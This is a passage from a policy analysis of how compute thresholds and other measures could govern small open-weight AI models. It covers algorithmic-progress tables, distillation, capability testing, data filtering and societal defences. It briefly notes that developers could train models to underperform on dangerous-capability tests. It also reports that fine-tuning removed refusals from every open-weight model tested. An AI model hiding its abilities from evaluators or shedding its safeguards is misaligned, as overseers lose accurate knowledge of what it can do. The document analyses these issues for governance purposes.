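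Frontier models can use the same tools and even more inference compute, so none of this makes a small model likely to reach a new ability first. Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing at the highest levels of compute spending. Heim and Koessler say developers should test a model together with its post-training improvements. That would deal with much of the problem for models above the threshold, but nobody has to run such tests on models below it.

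### How long until an ability falls below a threshold?

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The delay formula gives the number of years until developers could reproduce that ability with less compute. The columns for the two small models show when their training compute would be enough to reproduce it, assuming 36 trillion training tokens.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold | 6.5 × 10^24, a dense 30-billion model | 8.6 × 10^23, Qwen3-4B | 10^23, the lower European line |
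|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold per year, a government would have more than six years before the ability could appear in a model below even the lower European line. If it falls 60-fold per year, the government would have about 20 months. Both figures assume a constant rate over a thousandfold fall, which nobody has observed for a dangerous ability. A small model may also have too few parameters for some abilities, however efficient its training is.

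The threefold rate, which is close to the three estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is probably the best guide for abilities that need many obscure facts. For mathematics, programming and other tasks that a computer can check, a rate of 10- to 16-fold fits the evidence better. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives a median of 16-fold. In the comments, a critic of the method still thought a 16- to 26-fold fall was reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, for benchmark scores. Finding flaws in software probably belongs with the checkable tasks, because a program can test whether an attack works, but nobody has measured the rate for hacking directly.

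The 60-fold rate is too uncertain to plan around, but it shows how short the delay might be in a bad case. There is too little evidence to choose a rate for long tasks that a model has to complete without help.

The observed lag gives a rough check on the two rates. On Epoch AI's capability index, a small Qwen3.5 model was 11 to 14 months behind the frontier. If the earlier frontier models took around 10^26 FLOP to train, a dense 30-billion-parameter model would match them after 14 months at the tenfold rate and after two and a half years at the threefold rate. The agreement with the tenfold rate is loose, because developers have not published the compute of those frontier models and the Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts, which probably took much less compute than a dense one. Still, the threefold rate looks too slow for general test scores.

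A fixed threshold may stay useful for longer than the table suggests, because the largest training runs are also growing, by about fourfold per year according to Heim and Koessler. If that continues, an ability that first appears a year later will have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26. If the compute needed for that ability then falls tenfold per year, it would take 1.6 years to drop below the European threshold instead of one. For an ability that appears after another year, it would take 2.2 years. New abilities would therefore start further and further above a fixed threshold, which helps with early warning, but more and more ordinary models would also exceed it.

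A government that wanted to contain an old ability would have to keep lowering the threshold. If the compute needed for that ability fell tenfold per year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 after one year and 10^23 after two, where it would cover almost every small model on the market. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP by 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the article came out.

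Heim and Koessler describe this as a dilemma. Better methods are a reason to lower a threshold, because less compute now produces the same ability, but also a reason to raise it, because otherwise more small firms and universities will have to comply. They add that the threshold need not fall as fast as the compute needed for a given ability if society becomes better at dealing with the risk.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore make a strong case that limiting total compute may not stop frontier abilities from becoming common. Their model predicts convergence in the long run, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if small models always stay a year behind, they will eventually gain every frontier ability they can learn. The argument is strongest against export controls and other attempts to limit who gets compute. It applies less to the European threshold, which requires developers to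 test and report on large models but doesn't stop anyone from training small ones. Gundlach and colleagues also recommend acting while a few large developers are ahead, because rules can then focus on them.

Hardware that enforces compute limits would probably arrive too late to control abilities that already exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chips able to meter or restrict their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 2 × 10^23 after five and a half years, the low end of that estimate. The chips could still help to monitor the largest training runs at that time. Ansari notes that current thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves.

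### If small models depend on larger ones

Small models get much of their ability from larger models, which seems to give regulators another way to influence them. If a good small model can be made only by training it to learn from a large one, then rules for the large model take effect before the small one is trained. The large model's developer could discover a dangerous ability and restrict access before anyone trains a small model to have it.

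This works best while the teacher is closed. Its developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for customers who collect unusually large numbers of answers, and close their accounts. DeepSeek trained its students on perhaps 8 billion tokens of samples, which is a lot for one customer to request but much less per account if the requests are spread across many accounts.

Once someone publishes a large collection of the teacher's answers, the teacher's developer loses this control. Eight billion tokens are about 30 GB of text, which fits on a memory stick. Answers also reach the web through ordinary use, and developers may unintentionally train later models on them.

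If the teacher's weights are public, anyone can use it to generate as many answers as they want. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's parameters spreads its abilities immediately and irreversibly. Small students can then follow the release of a large open-weight model with almost no delay. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 and its six students in the same month.

Current thresholds also miss some of the most important teachers. R1 and Alibaba's two teachers for its small Qwen3 models were each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so their training compute did not trigger the strict European duties. A regulator who relied on small models' dependence on larger teachers would therefore have to monitor large open-weight models below the threshold as well as frontier models.

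A teacher isn't strictly necessary either. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone was clearly worse than the distilled version, but it solved about five times as many AIME 2024 problems as GPT-4o.

The extra cost is also small. At $2 per GPU hour, Alibaba's reinforcement learning for its 8-billion-parameter model cost about $36,000, compared with $3,600 for distillation, which worked better. The 8-billion-parameter model had already learned from a larger model's written answers, so the comparison doesn't show the full difference a teacher makes. But it suggests that a developer who lost access to its best teacher model could still build a good small model, though it would take longer.

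### What a delay is worth

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or careless people. Gundlach and colleagues speak similarly of a "governance window". How useful this time is depends on how early someone notices the ability and whether any defence can be ready before it spreads.

Small models probably trail the closed frontier in hacking by 13 to 17 months. If the developer of a frontier model discovers a new hacking ability on the day it releases the model, defenders have all of that time to prepare. If the discovery takes five months, they have only 8 to 12 months left. Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. A threshold helps mainly by making developers look for dangerous abilities early.

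In this case, a year helps defenders a lot, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws first. Even if small models later reach a similar level, large companies can run many more copies of their own models. But a fix works only after users install it, so some of the defenders' advantage depends on how quickly software companies deliver updates, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

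Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues point out that even with a very good protein model, defenders may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. The best use of the delay may be to make the physical steps of an attack more difficult, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, but they may need new laws and international cooperation, which can easily take more than a year.

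The delay may also be longer in biology, because biology depends more on specialised facts. At the threefold rate, the delay would be two and a half years for a dense 30-billion-parameter model. I would not rely on having all of that time, because a developer could release a large open-weight model with the same ability much earlier.

Small models can already produce scam emails, cloned voices and fake nude images, so a rule for larger models would give defenders no extra time.

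The period when only a few developers have an ability is also risky. Gundlach and colleagues call it double-edged because a small group could use that time to gain power over everyone else. They also suggest that a safe organisation could lengthen the period by investing heavily and getting further ahead. That would give it more time for safety research, but only if competitors did not respond by investing more.

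## What could regulators change or add?

No change to the compute threshold would bring small open-weight models under useful control without an unreasonable burden. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover hundreds of other models, and most proposals instead favour rules for a few large developers. For small models, the more promising measures leave the threshold unchanged. Developers can remove dangerous material from training data, and governments can make fraud, hacking and biological attacks harder whichever model an attacker uses.

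### Moving the number

To cover Qwen3-4B, the European Union would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 FLOP to below 10^24. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered at least 324 models by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). More than half of them met none of Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model, such as wide use or a high training cost.

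A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because training runs keep growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many. They assumed that the compute used for AI grows about fourfold per year, that 30 to 40 percent of it goes into training models for release, and that developers divide this training compute among models of different sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models covered by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

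| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

A list by Epoch AI provides a rough check on the forecast. It includes 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be, with the newest entries dating from mid-2025. The forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 average 34, so it was about right for mid-2025. For late 2026, the list gives only a minimum, and properly testing the figure of 77 would require a newer count.

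Many developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders can't count exactly. Epoch AI estimates some of it from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold and less than a third of the lowest estimate given earlier.

Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would be trained with over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, though both rely on the same database.

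Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models per year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan for. But the threshold would keep rising further above the compute used to train small models. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times the compute needed to train a dense 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens.

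A relative threshold could also release developers from their duties for reasons that have nothing to do with their own models. If one company used twenty times as much compute as anyone else, its competitors' next models could all fall below the threshold, even if they were more dangerous than the models covered the year before.

Most proposals still favour a higher or rising compute threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP for the EU, with regular reviews, according to Ansari. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes starting at 10^26 FLOP, then raising the threshold over time so that it affects only a few systems. The European Commission's research centre published six studies in October 2025 on subjects including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities,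 categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The Commission could use these studies in a revision.

### Counting more kinds of compute

A regulator could instead keep the threshold and change what counts towards it. Counting all of the teachers' compute would put even Qwen3-4B above 10^25 FLOP. However, a developer who trains on answers from a closed model usually can't know how much compute that model took. If the answers were copied from the web, the developer may not even know which model wrote them.

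Deciding where such counting should stop is also hard. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a company that uses a large model to discover a better design, then trains a new model with it using less compute than the threshold. They ask whether the new model should be covered because of how the company found the design, and raise similar questions about restarted training runs, failed experiments and models that keep learning after release. If American states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

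Another option is to give post-training more weight, since it improves a model more per operation than pre-training does. The total would then be

C_weighted = C_pre + w × C_post

where w is the weight. With DeepSeek's reported chip hours, R1 would cross 10^25 FLOP at a weight of about 37. With Epoch AI's higher estimate of its post-training compute, a weight of 10 would be enough.

Small models would need far higher weights to cross the threshold. If Alibaba trained its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on H100 chips at half their top speed, the weight would have to be about 260 for the version with reinforcement learning and about 2,600 for the one with on-policy distillation. Even at 260, spending about $44,000 on reinforcement learning would be enough on its own to cross the threshold. No single weight would cover good small models while exempting small developers.

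Counting inference compute would work for companies that run models for customers, because they can measure how much each customer uses. For people who run a model at home, it would work only if they reported their own use.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that training compute works best as a first filter, if regulators use it at all. If so, regulators would gain little by making the compute count ever more complicated, and what they do after applying the filter matters more.

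### Testing for dangerous abilities

The most direct approach is to test what a model can do. A regulator would use benchmarks for abilities such as deception or hacking, then review or restrict the models that score too high. Puri recommends this as a supplement to compute thresholds, but warns that the tests need expert staff and go out of date quickly, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them while keeping the abilities they measure.

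Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because a government institute can download and test them without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But an institute that has to wait for the release can find a dangerous ability only after other people have the model.

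The bigger difficulty is deciding which models to test. Puri's leaderboard alone had more than 5,000 open-weight models. Thorough tests also have to include modified versions, since users can retrain a model after downloading it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used nine kinds of modification with 40 settings each, or 360 trials per model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they know of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing modified versions beforehand.

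A quick first filter would make the task manageable. Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by searching public leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to be above that threshold. A regulator could do the same with the weakest model known to have a dangerous ability, and fully test only the models that match its score. Unlike a compute threshold, this filter would pick out strong small models. Its main weakness is that general scores are a poor measure of some abilities, especially in biology, so the regulator would also need short tests for each kind of danger.

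The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants capability tests to eventually replace compute thresholds. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes starting with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, having the regulator adjust it on a fixed schedule, and later introducing a capability-based definition with CAISI's help.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Entity-based regulation applies to a developer as a whole, so the regulator doesn't have to classify each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. They compare this with banking, where products change quickly and many rules depend on the size of the institution.

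One argument for rules that apply to whole companies is that a large company's small models can also be highly capable. OpenAI's o1-mini was far smaller than o1 and probably below every compute threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A company could also run hundreds of small models together as one system, which wouldn't necessarily be safer than one large model. Rules for the company could cover both cases, as well as risks that don't come from any particular model, such as a careless employee or a stolen training method. If a company split itself up to stay below the limit, courts could treat the parts as one business, as they already do in other areas of law.

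Such a rule could therefore cover small models from companies like Google and Meta, but it would exempt small firms. At 2 dollars per hour for an H100 chip, training Qwen3-4B would cost about 1 million dollars, and training a dense 30-billion-parameter model on the same text would cost about 7.4 million. Salaries and experiments add to this, but a firm could release several strong small models each year and still spend far less than 1 billion dollars.

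Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier became highly dangerous, and say they have no very good answer. If only a few firms made such models, a second set of rules for companies might work. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close international cooperation. They consider large investments in protecting critical infrastructure easier to justify.

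ARI combines the two approaches. Its rules would apply only to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would have to meet federal safety standards and let government examiners check their work. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's release for 72 hours, or for longer if they applied to a court. Under the same limits, they could recall a model already in use, but a recall would not work for weights that people had already downloaded.

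ARI limits its plan to a handful of companies because it thinks the most serious risks are concentrated there. This puts little burden on everyone else, but other measures would have to cover small firms' models.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If a developer removes dangerous text from the training data, the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with dual-use biology, which could help with both medicine and weapons. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions meant to indicate knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training.

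Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 percent of the model's training compute, though it also removed many harmless documents. Because it takes so little compute, filtering is one of the few safeguards that a small developer could easily use.

The protection from filtering is strong compared with other methods but modest in absolute terms. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 31 hours on one H100 chip, which costs about 60 dollars. An attacker would also need suitable text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. In one test, such a model could still answer questions about biological threats when shown a textbook or paper containing the answers.

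Results also differ between models and subjects. OpenAI researchers found that filtering didn't work for gpt-oss. Filtering generally seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or habits such as rudeness. Hacking is a difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

The effect of filtering may also depend on model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. If this pattern holds, filtering protects least in the smallest models, though these also have the least knowledge without filtering.

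Developers have also tried to make a finished model's refusals hard to remove, largely without success. They often report that a defence survives thousands of steps of hostile training, but in outside tests the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model with added defences. For every model, at least one kind of modification removed most of the safeguards while leaving general ability largely intact. Developers therefore couldn't yet comply with a law that required refusals to survive tampering.

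### Controlling release, hosting and hardware

A developer can release a model in stages, first as a monitored service and later as a download. This delays the download somewhat, but lets the developer discover unexpected uses while it can still withdraw the model. For a small model, the benefit is limited if a competitor has already released one that is about as good.

Regulators could require websites that host models to remove dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that platforms like Hugging Face struggle to find models that break their rules. Removal makes a model harder for casual users to get but doesn't affect existing copies, and there may be many of them. The larger gpt-oss model had more than 3 million downloads per month.

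Investigators can sometimes tell from a model's weights which other model it came from. This could help a platform find modified copies of a model it has banned, or help the police trace such a copy after a crime.

Governments could also regulate how people use models. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, such as checking customers' identities, and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. But this finding assumes that a cooperative company runs the model for its users. Ansari treats models run on home computers as a gap in coverage and notes that fine-tuning can remove any control built into the model itself.

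Hardware controls are more likely to detect a small model's training than its use. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses. In another survey, Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide their activity. Training Qwen3-4B would take a thousand H100 chips about three weeks, which a cloud company would notice.

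A rule would need a much lower threshold than past ones to make a company report a cluster of a thousand H100 chips. The revoked American executive order required reports on computing clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second, while a thousand H100s reach only about 10^18. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover a lot of ordinary research, and fine-tuning an existing model would still use far too little compute to stand out.

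### Preparing for attacks that use small models

Preparing society is the only option that doesn't depend on finding the model, its developer or its user. Puri recommends it, and so do Ball and Ramakrishnan, although they disagree with Puri about how far regulation should focus on large developers.

The cheapest defences are against fraud. Criminals took 2.9 billion dollars in 2023 by impersonating business contacts in emails, according to FBI figures cited by Puri. A company can stop many of these scams by phoning a number it already has on file before it changes payment details. This works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email, and even against a cloned voice, because the company makes the call itself.

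Automatic detection is less reliable. Puri suggests watermarking generated text or sound, and using models to recognise cloned voices. But a fraudulent call's script can look much like ordinary telemarketing, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can switch off watermarks that their software adds while generating text.

For hacking, the priority is to get security fixes to users faster. Attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox depend on a delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and software makers could remove that delay. Regulators could also require companies to provide security updates for a minimum number of years. These changes would be hardest for makers of cheap devices and for organisations such as hospitals, which often can't interrupt their systems to install an update. Puri notes that many organisations lack the staff and money for defences they already know about.

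In biology, defenders have to rely more on physical barriers. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening adds some cost and delay for researchers, and a single supplier that doesn't screen weakens the whole system. Puri also recommends identifying and protecting the other materials and data an attacker would need, which requires cooperation between many industries.

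### First arrival and spread

The measures that matter most depend on the ability. Fogelson and colleagues argue that abilities with a natural maximum will spread to cheap models, while those without one will stay concentrated among a few wealthy developers. If an ability spreads, rules will work only if many people comply or hardware enforces them. Writing a convincing scam email probably has a natural maximum, so rules for frontier developers can do little about it. Carrying out ever longer attacks on well-defended networks probably has none, so the largest models will remain the most important ones to watch for that ability.

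The table shows whether each option helps regulators notice a new ability when it first appears, limit the harm once it has spread, or do both.

| Option | First arrival | Spread | Would it reach small open-weight models? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed threshold | Yes | A little | Yes | Covers hundreds of other models |
| Higher or relative threshold | Yes | No | No | Moves further from small models each year |
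| Counting teachers' compute | Yes | A little | Some distilled ones | Developers often don't know the figure |
| More weight for post-training | Yes | A little | Only with very high weights | Would cover small developers' experiments |
| Capability tests after a cheap filter | Yes | Partly | Yes | Results may come after release |
| Rules for large developers | Yes | A little | Only those from large companies | Exempts small firms |
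| Filtered training data | No | Yes, mainly in biology | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Attackers can restore the knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant refusals | No | Barely | Yes | Failed in every model tested |
| Staged release | Partly | Delays it | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Competitors may release first |
| Duties for hosting platforms | No | Slows it | Yes | Existing copies remain |
| Monitoring of inference and cloud use | Yes | Only for hosted models | Not on home computers | Privacy and easy evasion |
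| Preparing society | No | Yes | Works whatever model attackers use | Slow, and needs steady funding |
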